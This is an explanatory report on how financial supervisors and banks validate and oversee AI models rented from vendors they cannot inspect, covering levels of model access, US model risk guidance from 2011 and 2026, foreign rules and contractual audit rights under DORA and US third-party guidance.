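# Supervising firms that rely on AI models they cannot inspect

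## What does it mean to depend on a model you cannot inspect?

Banks, insurers and other regulated firms now use artificial intelligence that another company built and keeps secret for part of their work. Much of it is built on foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on huge quantities of text, images and other data, and that customers use for many purposes. Few firms outside the technology industry have the expertise or computing power to train one, so they rent access. The firm's software sends text to the model, which runs on someone else's computers, and receives text back through an interface called an API. The firm never receives the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and it usually sees neither the training data nor the code. A model available only on these terms is called a closed model.

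A firm still answers to a regulator for work done by a model it cannot inspect. A bank, for example, must convince its supervisor, the public authority that checks whether it operates safely and legally, that the work is sound.

This kind of dependence has been growing. In the Bank of England's survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), third-party products made up a third of the AI uses firms reported, up from 17% two years earlier. Foundation models accounted for 17% of uses. These figures date from November 2024 and probably understate current dependence. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) listed a new round of the survey for 2026.

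### The parties, and who answers

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 customer messages a year, of which about 30,000 are complaints in the legal sense, which the bank must answer by a deadline. The bank buys software that reads every message, flags the legal complaints and drafts replies. The vendor has no model of its own. Its software sends each message to a closed foundation model through a cloud company's service and shows the output to the bank's staff. Such use is ordinary. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), AI customer support was the most common customer-facing use, with 74% of respondents at the pilot stage or beyond.

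The bank is the deployer, which means it uses the model in its own work and answers to a regulator for the outcome. The software company is the bank's vendor, or third party, because the two have a contract. The company that trained the model is the model provider. The bank has no contract with the model provider or the cloud company, so both are fourth parties, meaning suppliers that the vendor relies on. The supervisor's powers apply mainly to the bank, though some countries also let authorities oversee suppliers they have designated as critical.

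If the software misses one legal complaint in a hundred, 300 customers a year wait for a legally required reply that nobody is writing. Financial supervisors hold the bank responsible for those failures, because a firm that hands over a task keeps the responsibility for it. Large international banks accept this and plan around it, according to a case study in the consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). They describe an information gap, because they often see little of a supplier's training data or model details, and an accountability gap, because they answer for the results anyway. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the draft in June. The final version came out on 15 October with revisions on third-party risk and other matters, according to DIGIT's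 *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices are voluntary, and following them does not release a firm from its legal duties.

The rule makes sense because without it a bank could escape a legal duty by buying software, and a customer whose complaint went unanswered would have to pursue a company she had never heard of. Another reason is that the bank chose the product and decided how much to rely on it.

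Holding a firm accountable for a model presumes that the firm can find out how the model works. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, objects that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into, and wants them to ask their vendors hard questions. Large banks may get answers, but community banks have less bargaining power and rely on vendors to keep up with AI at all. Community bank executives told Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, that regulators should set standards to account for the added risk.

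### The ladder of access

How much a deployer can find out about a model depends on how much access it has. Levels of access can be roughly ordered, from reading about the model to having everything that went into making it.

The lowest level of access is documents alone. A model provider may publish a model card, which summarizes what the model is for, how it performed in the provider's tests and where it tends to fail. A reader learns what the provider chose to measure and disclose, but cannot check any of it.

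The next kind of access, known as black-box access, lets a firm send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. The bank can now feed in old messages that its lawyers have already classified and count the mistakes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a comparison of the kinds of evidence an AI auditor might use, treats this access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Repeated testing also works better on software than on people. An auditor who suspects bias can easily run a model on the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time, but cannot do this with a human recruiter.

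Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs also has clear limits. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Testers also cannot test the system's components separately. If an abusive but valid complaint produces no draft reply, the bank cannot tell whether the model failed or a filter blocked the message before it reached the model.

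Some providers offer a little more access through the same interface, though the customer still never holds the weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An API that returns these probabilities lets the customer see how close a decision was. If two messages are both marked "complaint", one at 98% and the other at 52%, the bank might reasonably send only the second to a person. Casper and colleagues note that the probabilities also help a tester search for inputs that make the model fail, since they show whether each attempt brings the model closer to the error. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the provider trains the model further on them. This can improve the model at the customer's task, and it can bring out abilities that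 ordinary questions don't.

A firm that holds a model's weights can run tests that it could not run without them. It can record the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Testers can use these to search for failures systematically and study which parts of the model produce a given behaviour. The firm can also keep a copy of the model that stays the same until the firm alters it.

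The highest level of access includes the training data and development records. With these, an investigator can trace a fault to a dataset or a decision, and can check whether the questions in a published test were in the training data, which would make a good score weak evidence of the model's ability.

The kinds of access do not fit neatly on a ladder. Casper and colleagues put the model card and the full training records in one category, "outside-the-box" access, because both are information about how the model was made rather than access to the model. Someone who has only the weights cannot evaluate the data. Papers also define the terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the training procedure and source code as part of "white-box" access, while Casper and colleagues use that term only for the model's inner workings. When a vendor says that an auditor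 had white-box access, a supervisor therefore needs to ask what the auditor was given.

Firms that rent a model usually have little access to it, though more than a complete outsider. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sorts investigators of AI incidents by what they can obtain, places the typical enterprise using a third party's model in a middle position. Such a firm has the logs, the prompts (the standing instructions sent to the model with each message), any document store the model draws on, and the settings that connect these, but not the weights or the training data. An outside regulator arriving after an incident typically starts with only inputs and outputs.

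That description fits the software company in the complaints example better than it fits the bank. The software company wrote the prompts and keeps the logs. The bank sees a flag and a draft. In a case like this the parties would typically hold the following:

| | Bank | Software company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents about the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flags and draft replies | Yes | Yes | The traffic it processes |
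| Prompts, settings and logs | Only if the contract provides for it | Yes | The traffic it processes |
| Token probabilities, fine-tuning | No | If the provider offers them | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Training data and development records | No | No | Yes |

Even the specialists a model provider invites to look for dangerous capabilities seldom get full access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for such evaluators. Only the highest includes full activations and gradients, and the paper calls that level "more experimental". A bank with a software subscription has far less access.

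### The 2014 dispute over vendors' risk models

Well before language models, banks relied on other models they could not inspect. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began a yearly exercise in which the largest US banks estimate how much they would lose in a severe recession and show that they have enough capital to survive it. The estimates come from models, some of which banks bought from specialist vendors.

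US regulators already expected banks to validate their models, meaning that people independent of the developers check whether a model is sound and fit for its use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had issued guidance on this in 2000, and it issued a fuller version with the Federal Reserve in 2011. Bought models were still being overlooked, and in 2014 the Fed told banks to validate them properly before the 2015 stress tests, which were to start in October 2014.

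The banks asked their vendors to show them how the models worked. Becker's *Black box blues* reports that the vendors refused, some more firmly than others, and that the previously private dispute started to become public. *Fed orders banks to break open black boxes*, a companion report, describes banks complaining that they could not get the information they needed, and some fearing that they would have to run the tests on unvalidated models. Both sides had reasonable positions. A vendor whose whole product is a method comes close to giving the product away if it shows the method to every customer. The banks could not easily check the model's forecasts against events instead, because severe recessions are rare.

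In this episode, the Fed pressed the banks, which in turn pressed the vendors they had contracts with. The vendors had the information and the least reason to share it. The Fed had some similar work to do on its own models. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2015) suggested that the Fed's inventory of its stress-test models should show which ones came from vendors or relied on them.

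Participants in the Fed's first climate scenario analysis, run with the largest banks in 2023, again complained that vendors' models were proprietary, as WatersTechnology's *US banks seek to open vendors' black box on green data* reported the following year. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but says the principles of model risk management still apply.

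### Why a credit score is easier to supervise

The vendors of 2014 knew how their models worked but did not disclose it, so disclosure could in principle have settled the older dispute. With a foundation model, disclosure would settle only part of the matter, because nobody has some of the information a bank would want. In one of the Financial Stability Board's illustrations, an insurer processes claims with a language model bought from a vendor that admits it does not fully understand how the model arrives at a given output.

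Credit scores are a useful comparison, since banks have long bought them without being able to see the formula. A score is a single number that estimates one thing, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, and the same application usually produces the same score each time. Within a year or two the borrower has either repaid or not, so a bank can judge the scores by comparing old ones with repayment records, without seeing the formula.

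A foundation model has no single purpose to judge it against. The model that sorts the bank's complaints may also be writing computer code for one customer and summarising contracts for another. Its provider will have tested it broadly, but almost certainly not on this bank's customers or on the legal definition of a complaint where the bank operates. The Financial Stability Board similarly criticises model cards for generally not being written with the financial sector in mind. These models also fit poorly with older supervision. The US agencies' guidance defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and it leaves generative AI out of scope as novel and rapidly evolving.

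The output is also harder to check. A lawyer can read a message and decide whether the complaints software was right to class it as a legal complaint, but the software's draft reply has no single right answer. It can be courteous, correct on five points and wrong about the date of a refund, and no record of later events will reveal the error unless the customer writes back. In another of the Board's examples, a firm using a language model to summarise prospectuses had no "ground truth" to compare the summaries with, and had to assign employees to check them against the originals.

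The same firm ran identical queries several times, hours and days apart, to see whether the answers stayed similar. Repeating them was necessary because language models usually choose each token partly by chance. The same message can produce two different drafts, and the model might flag a borderline message on one run and miss it on the next. A single correct answer shows that the model can get the case right, but not how often it does.

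The model can also change without the bank knowing. A provider can replace the model behind an API without the customer changing its own software, and the software company can switch to another provider's model. Some providers offer a pinned version, a fixed release that they promise not to alter until a stated retirement date, but the bank in the example would have to rely on the software company to choose it. Some large banks now search vendors' release notes for AI features that nobody at the bank approved. A bank that tested its complaints software in March may be using a different model by September, and the first sign could be a change in the tone of the drafts.

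## What do bank supervisors expect when a vendor withholds the model's workings?

Supervisors expect a bank to validate a vendor's model even when the vendor keeps its workings secret. If the bank cannot study the model itself, they expect it to put more effort into testing how the model behaves in the bank's own use. Most of the detail comes from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It covers model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number; the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

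The three agencies replaced that text in April 2026, but the 2011 version still explains more fully how to validate a model that someone else built.

### Effective challenge

The 2011 guidance rests on the idea of "effective challenge". Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Whether a challenge works depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in the verdict, because someone whose bonus depends on launching a product is a poor judge of the model behind it. They also need the skill to find faults and enough standing in the bank that managers act on what they find.

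Independence is easy to achieve with a closed model because nobody at the bank built it, though the unit that chose the product may defend its purchase. Informed criticism is harder because the vendor holds the information. The validator's influence is largely limited to the bank, so in practice she challenges the bank's use of the model more than the model itself. If she finds that an in-house loan model is too generous to self-employed borrowers, she can have the developers rebuild it. If she finds that the complaints software misses complaints written in Spanish, she cannot make the model provider retrain its model, but she can make the bank send Spanish messages to a person or refuse the software.

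### The three parts of validation

The 2011 text divides validation into three parts, all of which the agencies kept in 2026. Evaluating conceptual soundness means judging whether a model is well designed for its job. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works after launch as products, customers and markets change. Each part requires a different amount of information about the model's workings, so a vendor's secrecy hinders some parts more than others.

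When a vendor withholds a model's workings, the check of its conceptual soundness suffers most. For an in-house model that predicts loan defaults, the validator reads the developers' record of why they chose each variable and which alternatives they rejected, and checks that the development data resemble the bank's borrowers. *Validating Vendor Models*, by RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates such models for banks, lists what validators of a bought model usually lack: the chance to interview the developer, the code, adequate documentation, the development data, and a clear view of what the customer's own settings do.

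The validator has to work from what the vendor provides and from experiments. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks without full access to the code to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input slightly and watching the output. Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates the chance that a mortgage will default. The validator takes one application and changes only the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The model predicts a 2% chance of default at 80%, 3% at 90%, and 2.4% at 95%. Borrowers with less of their own money at stake usually default more often, so the drop at 95% needs an explanation. Perhaps the vendor had data on very few such loans. The validator then varies several inputs together to catch odd interactions, and sets them to extreme values to find where the predictions stop making sense.

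Benchmarking means running the same applications through another model and looking into the cases where the two disagree. According to the 2011 guidance, a disagreement does not prove the vendor's model wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction, and close agreement can give a false degree of comfort.

Both techniques also work on the complaints software, but they reveal less. The validator can rewrite one complaint politely, angrily, with spelling mistakes and without the word "complaint", and check whether the model still flags it. She can also send the same thousand messages to a second company's model. In the mortgage case, though, she could use a theory of borrowers to predict which way the answer should move. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model gets from a message to a flag, so she can judge whether the model is consistent but hardly whether its design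 is sound. Two language models trained on much the same public text may also share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. In 2026 the agencies made some allowance for models whose workings are hard to examine, though they were addressing conventional models. They wrote that examining the theory matters for some models, while benchmarking or interpretability measures, which estimate what drove an output, may be more practical for others.

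Outcomes analysis requires the least information from the vendor, since the bank can use its own repayment records and its lawyers' decisions on old messages. Back-testing, the usual form, compares forecasts with events from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. In-house validators know which period that is, but a bank that has not seen the vendor's data can be sure only about events after the model arrived, so it has little reliable evidence before it first uses the model. For forecasts that take years to check, the 2011 text recommends early-warning measures as a supplement to back-testing. A missed payment in a loan's first months could serve as one.

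A bank can do only part of the ongoing monitoring itself. Monitoring includes process verification, which involves making sure that only approved people alter the code and that a log records every change. A bank can do that for the data it sends and the systems that receive the output, but the vendor holds the log for the model. The bank can still study overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's output. If staff reverse 4% of the complaint flags in March and 11% in June, and the lawyers agree with the reversals, the software has probably got worse. Under the 2011 guidance, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, is a sign that a model needs revision. Overrides are less likely to reveal complaints that the software missed. Staff will notice a harmless message flagged as a complaint, but an unflagged complaint looks like ordinary post, and the person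 answering it may never ask whether a legal deadline applies.

Under the 2011 text, a bank that could not do the necessary checks before first use could still use the model. It was expected to record this, tell users and senior managers, and add compensating controls, such as restricting what the model could decide or also relying on a second model. The 2026 text similarly allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete in urgent cases, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

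### What the 2026 guidance dropped

The passage on vendors' models in the 2026 guidance is less than half as long as the one it replaced. The two compare as follows:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance, section VII |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a vendor's model | Banks should have appropriate selection processes | Nothing |
| How the vendor built the model | Banks should require developmental evidence explaining components, design and intended use | Banks should understand its conceptual soundness, design and development data |
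| The vendor's tests and known limits | Vendors should provide test results and state limitations and assumptions | Nothing |
| The vendor's checks after the sale | Banks should expect vendors to monitor performance, disclose the results and update the model | Nothing |
| Code the vendor withholds | Banks may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | Banks may lack code, data and methodology, but the same principles apply |
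| The bank's own checks | Banks should validate their own use, and monitor with their own outcomes | Banks should validate the product, monitor it and analyse outcomes |
| Changes made to suit the bank | Banks should document and justify them | Banks should document, justify and evaluate them |
| Knowledge inside the bank | As much as possible, in case the contract ends or the vendor closes | Nothing |
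| Loss of the model | Banks should have contingency plans | Nothing |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this as streamlining. Most of the removed text concerned work for the vendor. In 2011 the agencies told banks to require evidence from their vendors, and a bank could cite that sentence in negotiations. In 2026 they describe it as sound practice for a bank to understand the model, but they don't say where the bank should get that understanding.

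Examiners had used the older list too. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management Core Analysis Procedures*, an October 2025 module for bank examiners, has them check whether the bank's file on a vendor's model includes documents such as the vendor's developmental evidence, test results and statement of limitations. A bank whose vendor had sent nothing would have had to explain why these were missing.

The loss of the 2011 wording is limited because it never gave banks much leverage. It was already in force in 2014, when vendors of stress-test models refused to disclose the models' workings to customers. Separate federal guidance on third-party relationships also remains, and the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) describes it as covering a relationship from planning through contract negotiation to termination. The current guidance still gives banks reason to plan for a vendor's departure, but no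 longer in terms specific to models.

### How far the 2026 guidance reaches

The April 2026 guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot object merely because a validation report is missing, but can object to the harm that a badly checked model causes or threatens.

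The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They expect it to matter for smaller banks only if their models are unusually numerous or complex, or their business goes beyond traditional community banking. Many of the banks that depend most on vendors are below that threshold.

Footnote 3 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text), but other machine learning remains covered. For the excluded systems, the agencies wrote only that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls. The same OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew related documents, including the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

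In the bulletin, the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information, which is a formal call for public comment, "in the near future". It would cover model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, still described the request as forthcoming.

Examiners' general instructions have been moving the same way. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, Law360 reported in *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Examiners may therefore pay less attention to how banks validate closed models, because that work produces a lot of documentation and, when it goes well, no visible financial event.

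### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap on its own with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC prepared the document with the help of such a system, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

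According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework is not binding, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it even to assess themselves. Examiners are to fit their work to how much is at stake in each use and not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the rest. It applies only to examiners of OCC-supervised banks, which excludes state-chartered banks under the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

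Its organising principle is that controls could grow stricter as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the sophistication of the technology. The OCC's example is a simple rule-following program that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Sixteen components follow, grouped into six pillars. For the complaints software, an examiner might use them like this:

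| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the complaints software |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it send a reply, or only draft one? |
| Risk | What follows if it fails | How many customers miss a legal deadline? |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unsafe actions | Does a person approve each reply before it goes out? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Which manager answers for missed complaints? |
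| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, recovers and carries on | Can staff sort the messages by hand for a week? |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | When did anyone last test it, and on which messages? |

The OCC's framework lists third-party and vendor risk under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. Under that arrangement, an examiner would treat oversight of the vendor as part of the evidence that the bank's controls work. Other components also cover vendors. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that principles from model risk management may be instructive for AI, and that banks may adapt how often and how independently they check a system. The OCC's reasons for adapting include a system's non-determinism (the same input can yield different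 outputs) and its reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. A bank may also revisit its privacy controls when the model or the provider changes.

The framework uses the word "may" throughout. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that it still gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a cautious bank will probably read it as a list of likely questions. But it gives the bank little leverage with a vendor. The regulator has written that it demands nothing, so the bank cannot tell the vendor that its regulator requires an answer.

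### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

The closest British counterpart is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which has been in force since 17 May 2024. It sets out five principles that the authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects firms to meet. The statement applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover smaller banks without that permission, insurers or the British branches of foreign banks.

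SS1/23 defines a model much as American supervisors did in 2011, except that the output can be qualitative, so a drafted reply can count. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies its principles to models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the firm built or bought them. It also expects model risk to be higher where a model is hard to explain or its results are hard to reproduce, and both are true of language models.

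Under the British text, boards and senior managers remain responsible for models their firm buys. Firms should satisfy themselves that a vendor's model has been validated to the same standards they apply to their own models, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate their own use of the model, and monitor it against their own outcomes. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) adds that the documentation should be detailed enough for the firm to validate its use of the model. According to PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks* (2023), the regulator acknowledged that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information.

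The instruction about equal standards is very hard to follow for a closed foundation model. A bank that checks the design and data of its own models would need assurance that someone independent had done the same for the provider's model, and a model card does not give that assurance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that SS1/23 predates the wide use of generative AI and does not address all of its risks explicitly. British supervisors know about the difficulty. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) records that they discussed AI under SS1/23 with 21 firms in October 2025. In April 2026 Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told the Chancellor that they intended to build on the principles during the year. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation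 April 2026* (2026) made only minor changes. Firms with their own capital models now assess their stress-test models under SS1/23 too, and meeting its expectations is not a condition for permission to use their own capital models.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has extended its guidance to AI. The new version of Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and covers insurers as well as banks. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, the 2017 version applies, which covers only deposit-taking institutions.

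In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting on AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions. The guidelines would cover generative AI and AI agents. The consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and MAS proposed a transition period of twelve months after the final text, so on that timetable institutions would not have to meet the guidelines before 2027.

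A large British bank that uses the complaints software is already subject to a supervisory standard for it, and next year a Canadian bank will have one written with AI in mind. An American bank of any size is subject to general safety-and-soundness duties, consumer law and third-party guidance, but to no supervisory standard for validating the model.

### The argument over the American carve-out

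The first argument for leaving generative AI out of model risk guidance is that it fits poorly. A draft reply is not a quantitative estimate, and the 2011 definition of a model already required quantitative output, so the American guidance never clearly covered generative AI. The agencies also expect a failing model to be adjusted, recalibrated or redeveloped, but the customer of a closed model can at most adjust its output. Protiviti argues that the risks of generative and agentic AI extend beyond traditional model risk and expose limits in both the old and the new guidance. There is some support for this from Britain, where firms told the Bank of England that existing approaches to model risk may not be sustainable as AI spreads, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. If supervisors insisted on full validation, banks could end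 up using no language models, or producing long reports that establish little.

The objection is that banks have lost a standard to point to. A post on the community blog of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, gives the example of a lending system built on generative AI. The system is still subject to fair-lending law, the rules on telling rejected applicants why they were refused, New York's cybersecurity regulation and a growing body of state law, but the bank no longer has a single framework for defending it to anyone who questions it. Not everyone in the industry wanted to lose that framework. Six months before the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, the Consumer Bankers Association asked for clarifications but called the guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk, even as banks adopt AI.

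The line that the agencies drew is also awkward. A bank can flag complaints with an older text classifier, trained on past messages to output a probability, and that tool is probably a model under the April guidance. If the vendor replaces it with a language model that does the same job less predictably, the guidance no longer covers it, even though the same customers are waiting for replies. By the OCC's reasoning in November, risk should follow from consequences rather than technical sophistication, but footnote 3 sorts systems by their technology.

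The argument that the guidance does not fit generative AI is strongest for conceptual soundness and back-testing, and it barely applies to the 2011 passage on vendor models. A bank can ask a vendor for test results, known limitations and performance after the sale, and plan for losing the model, whether or not the model's output is a number. The agencies could have kept that passage for generative AI without the rest of the guidance.

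In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. He wrote that in September, before the OCC's framework appeared. Examiners may well have the tools they need, but a bank's negotiating position is a separate matter, and it is weakest for a community bank that rents a language model through a software company. Such a bank is usually under the $30 billion line, the guidance doesn't cover its tool whatever the bank's size, and the sentence that told it to require evidence from its vendor no longer exists.

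## What can a contract let a deployer see?

A deployer can also try to write access into its contract with the vendor, usually through an audit right, which lets the deployer, and often its regulator, examine the vendor's work. Supervisory guidance is addressed to the bank, but a vendor that signs an audit clause breaks the contract if it refuses the bank access.

Audit rights differ in what they let a deployer see. Suppose the bank negotiates audit rights with the company that supplies its complaints software. Access to records would let the bank's auditors read the log of every message and flag, the prompts in use each month and the file of past faults. Access to the premises would let them interview engineers and see who can access customer data. Access to the systems would let them run the software on messages they choose. Test results would show how often the software missed complaints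 in the company's own trials, including any it ran before the sale. If the clause extends to the regulator, its examiners can inspect all this directly, rather than seeing only what the bank collected.

An audit of a software company can only turn up what that company has, so even a very generous audit clause won't get the deployer the model's weights or training data if only the model provider holds them. The clause also doesn't bind the model provider unless the software company has obtained matching terms from it.

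### The terms that EU law prescribes

The European Union sets audit rights by law instead of leaving them to negotiation. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, aims to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when technology fails. It covers information and communication technology services, which almost certainly include software that sorts messages with a rented model. Article 30 lists what a firm's contract with a technology supplier must contain. Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) reproduces the article with the lawmakers' explanatory recitals.

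Every such contract must describe the service, name the countries where the supplier does the work and stores the data, set service levels, and provide for the firm to recover its data if the supplier goes bankrupt. It must also require the supplier to help with incidents, free or at a price fixed in advance, and to cooperate with the firm's supervisors, but none of these terms entitles the firm to inspect anything.

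Inspection rights come with services that support a "critical or important" function. DORA's definition includes functions whose defective performance would materially impair a firm's compliance with financial services law. A bank could reasonably put complaints handling on either side of that line, and the choice matters a great deal, because the contract for a critical function must also give the bank a right to monitor the supplier continuously. That right has several parts:

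- The bank, a third party it appoints and its supervisor get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. No other contract or internal policy may get in the way, so a supplier cannot grant an audit in the main agreement and then block it with a visitor policy.
- The parties may agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. This is a real difficulty for a provider that runs many customers' traffic through the same computers.
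- The supplier must cooperate fully with inspections and audits, and the contract must provide for details of their scope, procedure and frequency.

The same contract must include an exit strategy with a mandatory transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. Exit terms also support the audit right, because a bank that can leave in an orderly way can credibly threaten to do so if the supplier obstructs its auditors.

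Contracts for critical functions must set precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets, and this may be the most useful requirement for the complaints software. Suppliers usually promise uptime and response speed, but the bank could also ask for a target on missed complaints. If the software company agreed to flag 99.5% of the messages that the bank's lawyers classify as legal complaints, it could miss up to 150 of the 30,000 in a year, half the number in the original example. The bank could then hold the company to that target without knowing how the software meets it.

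A bank would probably get less access from a model provider than the word "unrestricted" suggests. The recitals explain the access clause by a firm's need to secure its digital resilience, and refer to the stability, functionality, availability and security of the service. Article 30 does not mention model weights, training data or explanations of outputs. A bank's lawyers could argue that unrestricted access covers them all, but a provider would answer that the clause exists to monitor how well it performs the service.

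Some suppliers cannot comply with the clause as written. In November 2024 someone asked the EU authorities how it could work for Finnish telecom operators, since Finnish law restricts who may see the data they carry. EIOPA, the European insurance and pensions authority, rejected the question (*DORA 134*) because it does not answer questions that would require a change to the law. These suppliers have to agree on the scope of access with each customer, and the customer carries the risk that its supervisor will find that scope too narrow.

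### The American list, and the proposal to drop it

US regulators suggest contract terms but do not prescribe them. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued in 2023, lists seventeen factors that a bank typically considers when it negotiates a contract, several of which affect what the bank can see. The guidance suggests periodic independent audits of the supplier and its relevant subcontractors, a list of the reports the bank will receive, and possibly a right for the bank to conduct its own audits. The supplier should be required to report compliance lapses and significant operational changes. Contracts should also make clear that regulators may examine the work and have access to the documents.

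Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether any cap on the supplier's liability is proportionate to their possible loss, and they should be able to end the contract without penalty if their federal regulator directs them to. For purchased software, the guidance mentions escrow as an option, where an outside party holds the source code and releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier becomes insolvent. Escrow works well for ordinary software. With the complaints software, the bank would get the company's code and prompts, but the code would still send each message to a model that somebody else runs.

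The guidance also covers what a bank should do when a vendor refuses its requests. A bank with little negotiating power should understand what it is giving up, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and consider using another supplier, doing the work itself, or negotiating jointly with other banks. If a vendor will not provide information, the bank can look for it elsewhere or add controls, and should document the limits of what it knows.

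On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed replacing the 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a shorter text that covers identifying risks, overseeing them proportionately, deciding which to accept, and governance. The proposal drops the lists of factors for contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring. Comments close on 16 December, a month later than first planned, and the banking agencies will rescind the 2023 guidance once the new version is final, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

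The proposal would also change which relationships deserve most attention. Under the 2023 guidance, banks should oversee critical activities more closely, including those with significant effects on customers. The proposal focuses instead on "higher-risk" relationships, which Morrison Foerster summarises as those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. Missing 300 legal deadlines a year looks like a non-trivial violation. But a vendor could plausibly argue that software that quietly misses complaints while running without interruption has not been disrupted in the ordinary sense of the word.

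### What a standard contract offers

OpenAI's published terms show what a customer gets from a model provider without negotiating. In the May 2025 version of its standard services agreement, OpenAI states that an independent auditor has evaluated its security policies, procedures and controls. It will send the customer the latest audit reports, which are confidential, on written request at most once a year.

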